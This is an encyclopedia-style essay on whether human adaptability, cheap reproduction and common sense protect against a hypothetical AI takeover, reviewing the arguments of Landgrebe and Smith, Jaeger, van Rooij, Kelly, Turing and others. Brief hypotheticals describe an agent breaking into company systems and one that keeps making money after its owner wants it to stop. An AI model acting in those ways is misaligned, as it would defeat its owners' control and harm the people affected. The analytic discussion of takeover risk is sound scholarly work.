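# Adaptability, Cheap Reproduction and Common Sense: Do Humans Hold a Lasting Advantage over Machines?

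## What the three claims say

In a hypothetical AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over decisions and resources, and humans can no longer take it back. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. One old reply to the worry is that people will always outmatch machines, because people adapt to almost anything, can be produced cheaply and without skilled labour, and have common sense, which nobody can program. Critics grant that people have long held these three advantages but expect machines to catch up.

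### The joke about unskilled labour

An old joke among aerospace engineers combines two of the three advantages. In its best-known wording, man is "the lowest-cost, 150-pound, nonlinear, all-purpose computer system" that unskilled labour, meaning parents, can mass-produce. Writers usually credit the joke to a 1965 NASA report, but no such report has been found. Their usual source is *Race Against the Machine* (2011), a book on automation and jobs by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. The web page *The Value of Man (…according to NASA in 1965)* is typical in giving the quotation, the book and the year, but no title or author for the report.

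The joke was in print before 1965. Today in Science History's *Servomechanism … mass-produced by unskilled labor* traces it through the work of the anthropologist Ashley Montagu, who called man a "150 pound nonlinear servomechanism" (a servomechanism is a device that corrects its own motion by feedback). The earliest reference it gives is to Montagu's article "Mechanisms in Anxiety", in the *Journal of Neuropsychiatry* for September–October 1963. Montagu was worried about overpopulation, so he treated the ease of making people as a problem rather than something to boast about. He used the line again in a paper that a congressional subcommittee printed in 1965 with its hearings on the population crisis. That printing may have something to do with the NASA date, but there is no documented link.

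Other attributions are earlier or undated. *Quotations on flying*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), attributes a 1949 version to Wing Commander H. P. Ruffell Smith of the Royal Air Force. In it, he concedes that man is worse than a "black box" at certain specific things, but calls him more flexible and reliable, easy to maintain, and possible to manufacture with "relatively unskilled labour". If the date is right, the joke is older than NASA, which opened in 1958. Historic Spacecraft's *Space Exploration Quotes* attributes a similar, undated line to the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Other versions are credited to the test pilot Scott Crossfield. He is a plausible candidate because his autobiography, *Always Another Dawn* (Crossfield and Blair, 1960), describes his ambition to help design the most advanced aircraft possible and then fly it himself. No original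 document confirms that any of the three men wrote the joke, and its origin remains unknown.

### Pilots and automatic systems

The joke reflected a serious debate in the late 1950s and the 1960s, when engineers, pilots and politicians argued over whether spacecraft needed people on board and how much those people should be allowed to do. People working on Project Mercury, the first American programme to put a person in space, were divided on the question. Through 1959 the rocket engineers at Huntsville, Alabama, thought of the astronaut as a passenger and wanted fully automatic safety systems. Soviet engineers, too, often regarded the cosmonaut as the weak link in the control system.

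According to *Machine-Rating the Men*, a chapter of NASA's history of Project Mercury, the developers had lost much of their faith in automation by the middle of 1960 after trouble with various automatic systems. They now thought the success of a mission would depend primarily on the adaptability of the man in the capsule. Engineers added handles and pull rings that duplicated virtually every automatic function in the mission sequence. The astronaut had more than 120 controls within reach, and his handbook listed 156 things he might do if equipment failed. A training plan of January 1960, which *Management Learns Its Limits* reproduces in part, required every command from the ground to go through the pilot, or to have his agreement, as long as he was conscious. Robert Voas, the astronauts' training officer, later insisted that the astronaut was "not a mere passenger". The pilot could, for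 example, steer the capsule in one axis with the manual jets while the autopilot held the other two.

The most specific evidence for the pilot came from McDonnell, which built the capsule. Its staff coded every probable failure on punch cards and worked out what an astronaut could do about each. By June 1960 the printouts indicated that over a third of the failures would not show up on instruments or warning lights, though a person might still notice them through an odd sight, sound, smell or vibration. This was an analysis of predicted failures, not a record of flights. As many as 18 different failures could produce the same set of cues, and sorting them out took another year. The engineers used the early results to find malfunctions that needed new indicators, and so began building some of the human advantage into the machine.

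Calling an astronaut "lowest-cost" and the product of unskilled labour leaves out his life support and training. The capsule had to give him oxygen, remove his carbon dioxide and sweat, and keep him at a bearable temperature. At the end of January 1960, neither the cabin system nor the suit system had passed its 28-hour test. The seven astronauts also spent long hours in simulators, practising far past the point of visible improvement so that they would act almost by reflex under stress.

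### Basic terms

The automatic systems of 1960 did what engineers had wired them to do. The AI systems at issue today mostly get their abilities differently, and discussing the argument about takeover requires a few terms to describe how.

A *model* is a trained AI program, stored as a large file of numbers called *weights*. When a user types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. *Training* is the costly one-time process that sets the weights. In outline, the computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Engineers choose the data and the procedure, but they do not program the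 resulting skills line by line.

*Inference* is running a trained model to do tasks. Copying the file of weights is easy, but each running copy needs its own computing power. An *agent* is a model that works over many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a program that executes code, or a robot arm. Software passes the goal to the model, carries out the action its output specifies, feeds the result back in, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or someone stops it.

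An event counts as a *takeover*, as defined above, only if humans cannot reverse it. It need not involve robots or a war. If an agent breaks into a company's computers and the staff shut the agent down a week later, that is a serious incident but not a takeover.

### The claims as premises

None of the three advantages rules out a takeover without a further premise about what a takeover would require of the machines.

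*Adaptability* is the ability to handle situations one was neither trained nor built for, after little experience of them. According to the argument from adaptability, AI systems that tried to seize control would meet situations nobody had prepared them for, including some their human opponents created on purpose. On this view, people would find a way to keep control or win it back because they can cope with such situations and machines cannot.

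According to the argument from *cheap reproduction*, lasting control belongs to the side that can replace its losses and grow. People can do this without factories or specialists, while machines can multiply only with chip plants, power stations and the skilled workers who run them. Machines therefore could not outlast a human population that refused to help them.

*Common sense* is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes that people use without stating it, and the ability to apply that knowledge. Anyone who wants to control a society has to deal constantly with its people and physical things, which takes common sense. Nobody can write common sense into a program, so an AI system that tried to do this would make blunders that exposed or defeated it.

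Each argument claims that people have an advantage over machines and that a takeover would require the ability in question. The second claim can be disputed even if the first is correct, because an attacker may not need to match its victim in everything. Defenders of the arguments need only one advantage that is both permanent and necessary for a takeover, so a critic has to answer all three by showing, for each, either that machines could gain the ability or that they could take control without it.

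### Four strengths of each claim

People who say that machines lack common sense or cannot adapt may mean quite different things. Each claim has at least four versions.

| Strength | Adaptability | Cheap reproduction | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No possible machine could cope with the unfamiliar as people do. | No possible machine could multiply without skilled human labour. | No possible machine could have everyday knowledge and apply it. |
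| Not by present methods | The current way of training models cannot produce the ability, however much data it uses. | The current way of making chips and robots will always need skilled people. | Neither written rules nor training on data can supply it. |
| Not yet | Existing systems still fail where people cope. | Existing factories still need people. | Existing systems still make mistakes that no adult would make. |
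| At a higher cost | Machines can learn to cope, but need far more practice than people. | Machines can multiply without skilled human labour, but at a greater expense than people. | Machines can acquire it, but with far more data than a child needs. |

An advantage of the "never" kind is a *permanent barrier*, which no machine could overcome with any method or budget. The other three rows describe a *capability gap*, an advantage that exists now but could disappear with better methods, more data or more hardware. If the "never" version of a claim is true, so are the "not by present methods" and "not yet" versions, but those can be true when the "never" version is false. The "at a higher cost" version differs from the others because it means that machines have the ability but at a higher cost than humans.

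The versions also require different evidence. Researchers can test a "not yet" claim by giving existing systems the task. A "not by present methods" claim requires an explanation of why those methods fail, which must also show that developing them further would not help. A "never" claim requires an argument from principle, because it covers machines that nobody has designed and so cannot be established by listing machines that failed. One working machine would refute it.

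Each claim supports a different conclusion about takeover. If machines can never get something they need for a takeover, they will never take over. If they only lack it for now, people are safe until machines acquire it, which could take a century or a year. If machines can get it but at a higher cost, people are safe only until someone is willing to pay.

In practice speakers shift from one version of the claim to another, usually a stronger one. Crossfield's autobiography gives an example from 1947, when he was a student at the University of Washington. His professor, Frank Kirsten, told an advanced engineering class that the jet engine had no future because it burned too much fuel. His evidence was about the cost of running the engines of that day, but his conclusion covered every jet engine that would ever be built. He needed a reason why fuel consumption could not fall, or why nobody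 would put up with it, and in Crossfield's account he gave none. Crossfield objected that an earlier expert had dismissed the cantilever wing, which by then was on almost every aeroplane. He then drove to the university's wind tunnel, where students were testing a model of the Boeing B-47, a six-engine jet bomber. A descendant of that bomber, the Boeing 707, became the first American jet airliner.

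Kirsten's mistake illustrates the missing step, but it does not prove that every such prediction fails. Crossfield concluded that everything in aviation is subject to change, which is as sweeping as the claim he objected to. Some limits are real. Engineers have never built a perpetual-motion machine, for example.

The participants in the spaceflight dispute were often more careful than those who now repeat their joke. The journalist David N. Kaye reported that von Braun was asked whether instruments should go into space instead of men. Von Braun replied that Columbus could have stayed at home until Europe learned to build unmanned ships, which could have scooped up some sand and sent back photographs, "but history would have been different." He was arguing about what would be lost by waiting, and he allowed that such machines might one day exist. AGARD (1973), NATO's advisory group for aerospace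 research, limited its claim to a period of years, writing that the need for man as an integral part of aerospace systems "seems likely for the next decade."

The Mercury evidence is similarly modest. The developers' automatic systems did not yet work well enough, and the developers began to think that training people might be simpler and safer than making the machines faultless. This supports the claims "not yet" and "at a higher cost" only for the electromechanical equipment of 1960. The joke about the "lowest-cost" computer is a remark about price. It becomes a claim about every possible machine only when someone uses it to argue that machines will never take control.

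## The case that machines can never catch up

Most sceptics stop short of claiming a permanent barrier. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, doubts that today's humanoid robots will learn to use their hands well, which leaves open what later robots might do. A few authors do argue that machines can never catch up, usually on the grounds that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is impossible in principle. AGI means a machine that could equal people across the whole range of mental tasks, not just one, such as chess. If they are right, machines will never fully match human adaptability or common sense.

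### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the boldest claim. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. The writer of Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* went looking for the best book-length technical argument against imminent AI catastrophe and settled on theirs. It runs roughly as follows:

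1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can construct a mathematical model that captures the whole behaviour of a complex system.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. A machine could equal human intelligence only by reproducing the behaviour of the system that generates it.
5. Therefore no computer will ever equal human intelligence.

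"Complex" is a technical term here. A machine with thousands of parts may be merely complicated, because a set of equations still describes what it does. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, list six marks of a complex system, which in plain words are these:

- *Evolutionary character*: the system changes its own make-up, so that new kinds of parts and behaviour appear.
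- *Dependent interactions*: the effect of one part on another depends on which parts they are and what state they are in.
- *Force overlay*: several physical forces act on the same parts at once.
- *Non-equilibrium dynamics*: energy keeps flowing through the system, so it never settles down.
- *Context dependence*: its behaviour changes with its surroundings, so nobody can study it properly in isolation.
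- *No stable phase space*: a phase space is the set of all states a system could be in, and here that set itself keeps changing.

They argue that such systems are *non-ergodic*. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. In a non-ergodic process the two averages differ, or the long-run average does not exist. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds the average holding is more than 130 times the stake, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a per cent of the stake left.

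The connection with AI lies in training, which looks for the weights that give the smallest average error on a sample of examples,

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where f is the model, each x is an input, each y is the right answer to it, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is. A small average error on the sample is a good guide to later performance only if the later cases come from the same distribution, which means the same mix of cases in the same proportions. People and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the cases a model meets in use will always differ from those in its training. A good record then guarantees nothing.

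They answer two common objections. One relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network (the type of program behind most current AI) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy. They point out that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The theorem also assumes a fixed function, and they deny that human behaviour is one.

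The other objection is that the brain is a physical object and a computer can in principle simulate any physical object, as the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is physical. They reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the right equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can obtain. Even a perfect simulation would reproduce the history of one brain but would not predict the open world around it.

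Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep their core argument in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and also apply it to *large language models*, the text-trained models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They regard a language model as a partial model of a complex system. It can, for instance, produce mostly correct grammar without capturing the thinking of a person who writes grammatically.

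The best reply is that a machine does not have to reproduce the brain's behaviour to do the same work. An engineer would need something like the state of all those particles to predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but a partial model may be good enough to build a program that gives sensible answers. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind with a weather forecast's partial emulation of the weather. This comparison helps their critics, because a partial forecast can be good enough to steer a ship around a storm. They also grant that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. If partial models can do some of the work, anyone who believes in a permanent barrier has to show what limit they cannot pass, and the list of six marks does not identify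 one.

Non-ergodicity does not establish the limit either. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of school mathematics describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this but say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, because those lack regular, recurrent patterns. But human language and conduct have many recurrent patterns, or nobody could learn a language or run a shop. There may be too few for a machine to match people everywhere, but that is a matter of degree, and a model may succeed without a guarantee that it will.

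People have no such guarantee either. A child's experience is also a limited sample of a world that will change. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. If so, coping with an unpredictable world does not require a mathematical model of it, since the brain copes without one. They can answer that a computer has only models to work with. That is true, but the program would need only a model that produces suitable responses, and whether such a model can exist is the point in dispute.

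It is also unclear how permanent the barrier is meant to be. When the book first came out, Smith told the University at Buffalo, in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. That condition is very demanding, but it leaves open the possibility that the barrier could be overcome. In 2026 he and Landgrebe wrote that they do not think the human mind can create that mathematics, even with the help of computers. This is a judgement about human mathematicians, which they do not prove.

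### The argument from life

Johannes Jaeger, of the University of Vienna, starts from biology. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, compares organisms with algorithms, by which he means step-by-step procedures that a computer can carry out. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Organisms make and maintain themselves, so they have goals of their own, the first of which is to stay alive.
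2. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and targets from people, so it has no goals of its own.
3. Most problems in the real world are ill-defined, and only a being with its own goals can decide which features of a situation matter.
4. General intelligence includes setting goals and dealing with ill-defined problems.
5. Therefore no algorithm will have general intelligence, however large it is.

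Biologists call self-manufacture *autopoiesis*. In a living cell, chemical reactions produce proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only because the cell keeps its internal conditions within narrow limits. It controls those conditions by regulating what passes through its membrane, which is made of the same proteins and fats, so each process depends on the others. The molecules that read the cell's genes are themselves products of those genes, so the cell has no separate software and hardware. But computer designers keep the two as separate as they can. A program can sit in storage for years without using energy to stay in existence, and it does not build the computer it runs on. Jaeger treats this as a fact about agency, but it also bears on the argument from cheap reproduction.

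The step from self-manufacture to intelligence depends on relevance. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) compares two organisms in water. To a single-celled paramecium, water is syrupy, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body instead. What matters about the water depends on the creature and on what it is trying to do. A programmer who wants a machine to find the relevant features of a situation must first limit what it searches through, which already requires a decision about what is relevant, and so on without end. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been raising a related objection to AI since the 1970s.

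Jaeger says that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, while an algorithm operates in a "small world" of well-defined data. He counts seven ingredients of general intelligence. He thinks reasoning, problem solving and learning can follow formal rules to some extent, but common sense, setting goals, handling ambiguity and finding new ways to represent knowledge cannot.

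The main difficulty for this argument is that a goal given from outside can still be effective and harmful. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and a degree of autonomy, and that they beat people at chess and Go. If an agent told to make money keeps doing so after its owner wants it to stop, it is a problem whether or not it "truly" wants anything. Jaeger distinguishes systems with real agency from those that only mimic it, but a takeover would depend on how a system behaves, not on which kind it is.

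The claim about relevance has more force, because a machine that could not tell what mattered would soon fail at anything complicated. Its weak point is the idea that relevance must come from a struggle to stay alive. Jaeger himself says that evolution gave bacteria their ability to tell food from poison, and nobody wrote down rules for it. Training a model doesn't require written rules either, and it too may produce something that picks out what matters for a task. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the people who set up the training chose the target, so the model is still working in a small world. They may be right, but a small world may still be big enough to hold most of the tasks people care about.

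Some researchers also reject his narrow idea of computation. Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, a contributor to *Discussion on the Relationship between Computation, Information, Cognition, and Their Embodiment*, treats computation as information processing in any physical substrate. By that definition a cell computes, which makes the distinction between life and computation less clear. It doesn't show that a digital computer can do what a living thing does, because a cell may compute in ways that a chip cannot.

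Jaeger's conclusions vary in strength. He writes that a language model will never set its own goals, but elsewhere he calls AGI only "extremely unlikely" within "the current algorithmic framework". He also predicts that if anyone creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory, which concedes that an artificial system could have general intelligence. So his argument, if it works, is against present methods, and it doesn't rule out a takeover by machines partly grown from living cells.

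### The argument from computational cost

Landgrebe, Smith and Jaeger all deny that a computer could capture human thinking. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, and so possible on a computer in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can, in practice, build a machine that thinks like a human by training it on examples of human behaviour.

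They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The argument is:

1. Dr Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour at will, without errors or bias.
2. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
3. A program that behaves in a human-like way, and that fits in her computer's memory, does exist.
4. She needs only a modest chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing.
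5. Even so, no method can find one in a feasible amount of time once situations become complicated.
6. Real engineers have worse data and a harder target, so they cannot do it either.

Each example is a pair (s, b) of a situation and a behaviour, coded as strings of ones and zeros. The engineer draws pairs from a distribution D, which contains the behaviours people might show in each situation. For a situation s, let B_s be the set of human-like behaviours and B the set of all possible behaviours. Random guessing then succeeds with probability |B_s|/|B|, where the bars stand for the number of items in a set. The engineer has to find a program A for which

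Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the length of a situation's description, and ε(n) is the margin over guessing. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The chance of finding such a program must meet the same minimum. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning, and their Ingenia Theorem is that it is *intractable*.

A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². An intractable problem has no such method. The difference soon becomes enormous. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The theorem assumes that a large family of well-known hard problems, called NP-complete, has no fast solution, which is widely believed but unproved.

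The proof links the engineer's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples from some distribution and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable. If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, the solver could run it on the samples, test the resulting program on fresh samples, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if none did, a perfect program almost certainly would not. The fast method would therefore solve an intractable problem, so no such method exists.

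In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) of the University of Toronto points out a gap between this proof and the conclusion, which is that the meaning of D changes. D contains human behaviour in the description of the problem, but in the proof it can be almost any distribution, as long as a computer can draw samples from it efficiently. The proof shows that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

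Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to label those photographs is impossible, yet neural networks learned to do so years ago. The same kind of substitution would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones, which is trivial.

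Human behaviour is also highly structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learner whose design suits such structure can succeed where a blind search would take far too long. For example, networks that label photographs do well partly because their design suits the way natural images look. In a lecture that Neerlandistiek (2024) reported, Van Rooij herself presented the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a design.

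Guerzhoy also considers a way to repair the proof. People can follow procedures such as encrypting a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the encrypted text from examples. But that is hardly a natural test of human-like intelligence, and the task changes completely if the data include the key or the person's intermediate steps. Saving the proof would require finding human behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting.

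He does not claim to have proved that AGI is achievable. Human behaviour might still be too hard to learn, and no known design is certain to suit it. The idealised conditions do not settle the matter, because van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's task easier in several ways but much harder by requiring a method that also works on distributions unrelated to people. Even a successful proof would cover only machines that behave like humans, and not a system that failed Dr Ingenia's test because it did a job well in an unfamiliar way.

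### Kelly's argument from many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, made a less formal case in a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". His target was the idea that machines will outgrow people in general and then take over. The part of it that concerns a human advantage goes like this:

1. Intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.
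2. Every mind is a compromise between abilities, and no mind, human or artificial, is good at everything.
3. Copying human thought in a material other than living tissue will be limited by cost.
4. Therefore machines will think differently from people but will not surpass them across the board.

Kelly is surely right that something can be good at one task and bad at others. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and useless at everything else. But one thing can still be better than another in every way that matters. A modern phone is faster than a desktop computer from 1990, has more memory, and is lighter. The compromises between abilities also depend on the resources available. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, but a data centre has neither limit. And if one program cannot combine two abilities, its owner can run two programs.

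The claim about cost has a similar weakness to the premise that intelligence requires reproducing the brain. Human tissue may well be the cheapest medium for an exact copy of human thought, but a machine that gets the same results by other means can avoid that expense. Kelly's argument is strongest as a warning against assuming that a machine skilled at one task will be skilled at all the others. Kelly gives no reason why the costs must stay high forever, so the argument supports the "at a higher cost" version of the human advantage, not a permanent barrier.

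### What the arguments predict

The clearest prediction, and one of the oldest, comes from *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019). Landgrebe and Smith argued that the behaviour that occurs in human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, that no program can therefore emulate it, and that AGI would have to emulate it. Three years later ChatGPT was holding conversations with the public. The prediction has failed if "emulate" means conversing well enough for ordinary purposes. It still stands if the word means responding as a person would in every possible conversation, but a machine could then be an excellent conversationalist and still fail the test.

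More recently, Landgrebe and Smith have predicted that machines will do badly on tests whose material is new, hidden during training and constantly renewed, because in their view models cannot handle sequences of words that were missing from their training data. Taken literally, this is false, since people type sentences every day that nobody has written before and language models answer them. A weaker version can be tested. Landgrebe and Smith point to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which the best models scored about 80 per cent. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, audited 138 of the problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some models could also reproduce the reference solutions, which strongly suggests that the solutions were in their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which its makers designed to avoid such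 leaks, leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out in 2025.

Landgrebe and Smith note that SWE-bench Pro is also harder by design, so leaks explain only part of the drop. They also accept that a flawed test cannot show that a machine lacks an ability. Their argument would gain support if scores kept rising on leaked material but stayed low on fresh material. Steady gains on fresh material would count against it.

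Jaeger expects machines to fail when they have to choose goals, use common sense in context, deal with misleading information or look at a problem in a new way. Researchers can test most of this by giving machines vague or badly posed tasks. They cannot test whether a success is genuine or mimicry, because he bases that distinction on how the system came about, not on how it performs. In 2023 he made the more concrete forecast that AI would, for the foreseeable future, depend on people to mediate its effects on the world. Researchers can check this by counting how many steps of a job an AI agent completes without a person approving or performing them.

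Van Rooij and colleagues predict that a model's errors cannot be kept small as situations become more complicated, and that rigorous tests will reveal behaviour quite unlike a human's. A tester could make situations gradually longer and more involved and see whether the model's accuracy falls towards chance while people's does not. But they also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Under that rule no good result by a model could count against the prediction, so a fair test has to set in advance how human-like a model's behaviour must be to refute it.

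Kelly's claim about cost is the easiest to track because prices are public. If the same work keeps costing more from a machine than from a person, year after year, that supports his argument. Falling prices would not refute his claim about faithful copies of human thought, but few buyers of machine work need a faithful copy.

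## The case that the human lead is temporary

People who expect machines to catch up with humans seldom claim to know how it will happen. They argue that the human brain proves it is possible, and that the machine abilities researchers can measure are growing quickly. They also object to the sceptics' evidence, which is the oldest part of their case.

### Turing's replies of 1950

In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950), a British mathematician who helped found computer science, answered a series of objections to thinking machines. He grouped some of them as "arguments from various disabilities". According to these arguments, machines may do many things, but nobody will ever make one do X. His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and behaving in as many different ways as a person.

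Turing noticed that people rarely gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Someone living in 1950 had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one. They would naturally conclude that all machines had to be like that. Turing compared this with English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that there is no point in learning French.

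He also explained why the sample was misleading. The variety of a machine's behaviour depends on how much it can store, and until shortly before he wrote, very few machines could store even a thousand digits. The machines people knew were therefore limited partly by their hardware, which could improve.

The objection from the "informality of behaviour" is closer to the claim that nobody can program common sense. No rulebook tells a person what to do in every situation. A driver knows to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault might show both at once. According to the objection, machines follow rules and people have no complete set of them, so people cannot be machines. Turing replied that this confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions a person can consciously obey, such as "stop at red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied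 to a human body, and his example was that a man will squeak if you pinch him. The lack of a complete rulebook does not show that there are no such laws.

It is also hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether it follows exact rules. Turing had written a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried. Today's models are a far larger example. Every step of their arithmetic is exact, yet nobody wrote down the rules of conduct that their answers seem to follow. Turing expected something of the sort. He estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a convincing conversationalist by hand, and proposed building a simpler "child machine" and teaching it.

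His diagnosis explains how someone could come to believe on poor evidence that machines will never do X, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. It also doesn't apply to Landgrebe and Smith, who argue from the nature of complex systems, not from a sample of disappointing machines. The warning about small samples applies equally to anyone who extrapolates decades ahead from a few years of progress.

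### The existence proof

The brain is a better reason to think that these abilities can be built. It is about 1.4 kilograms of matter, and it has both adaptability and common sense. Our remote ancestors had neither. Natural selection produced both abilities by preserving chance variations that helped their carriers leave offspring. So some arrangement of matter has these abilities, and a process without foresight can find it. Engineers can do things that evolution cannot, such as test a design on paper, borrow a part from an unrelated design, or scrap everything and start again. The philosopher David Chalmers defended an argument of this kind in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010).

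The same reasoning applies to cheap reproduction, although people seldom make the connection. A bacterium is a physical system that gathers raw materials and copies itself without skilled labour.

If "machine" means anything that people could build, this refutes the "never" version of the three claims. It does not settle what a digital computer can do, which is what Landgrebe, Smith and Jaeger dispute, because their arguments are compatible with the existence of brains.

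The existence proof also doesn't show how much computation human-level machine intelligence would require. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that repeating evolution on a computer, by simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, so even the low estimate would require a machine roughly 300 trillion times faster. Engineers would not have to repeat the whole process, since evolution also produced traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems and feathers, but nobody knows how much computation they could save.

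Evolution's success may not be good evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012) that anyone who asks how hard it is must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants would look back on an unbroken line of successful ancestors, just as we do. Abilities that evolved more than once are more informative. Octopuses and crows both solve problems cleverly, though their lineages separated more than 500 million years ago. At least part of the route to intelligence was therefore probably not a fluke, although only one lineage went on to build computers.

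### Moravec's paradox

Anyone who argues that the human lead is temporary has to explain why machines have stayed furthest behind at the things people do with the least effort. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

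His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, grasping and moving about for hundreds of millions of years, and selection has given them large, efficient brain circuits for these tasks. Those circuits work outside awareness, so a person who picks up a cup doesn't notice the calculation involved. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. The brain has no comparable circuits for long division, so it has to work slowly and consciously, which feels hard. The effort people feel therefore reflects how well their brains suit a task, and is a poor guide to how much computation the task needs.

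The paradox explains why the human lead has lasted so long without implying that it is permanent. Moravec expected it to end. In a 1998 article he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he estimated that it would take 100 trillion. He thought cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. A single high-end AI chip now performs around 1,000 trillion simple operations per second, though it isn't cheap. No robot yet has the all-round skill of a person, so either his estimate was too low or hardware was never the only obstacle.

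The age of a skill is also an unreliable guide to when machines will acquire it. Sight evolved long before language, yet programs could label photographs well years before they could hold a conversation. The contrast between human and machine abilities may look neater than it is because researchers focus on tasks that divide the two, and rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as adding two and three, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

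### The advantages of a digital mind

Machines that caught up with humans would not necessarily stop at the human level. Bostrom's book lists ways a mind running on computers could outdo a biological one, and most of them follow from ordinary facts about hardware and files.

*Speed* is the machines' most obvious advantage. A nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor goes through some two billion cycles. But billions of nerve cells work at once, so a computer does not think ten million times faster. So far, AI agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks the agents complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems.

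Signal speed limits the size of a brain, as do the skull and the energy supply. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, so a brain can be at most 60 centimetres wide if a message is to cross it and return within a hundredth of a second. With the same time limit, a computer whose signals moved at the speed of light could be 1,500 kilometres wide.

*Editability* means that engineers can change a model's weights, measure the effect and restore the old file if they dislike the result. Nobody can do this with a brain. But the weights aren't labelled by function, so engineers mostly change them through more training and find out afterwards what else changed.

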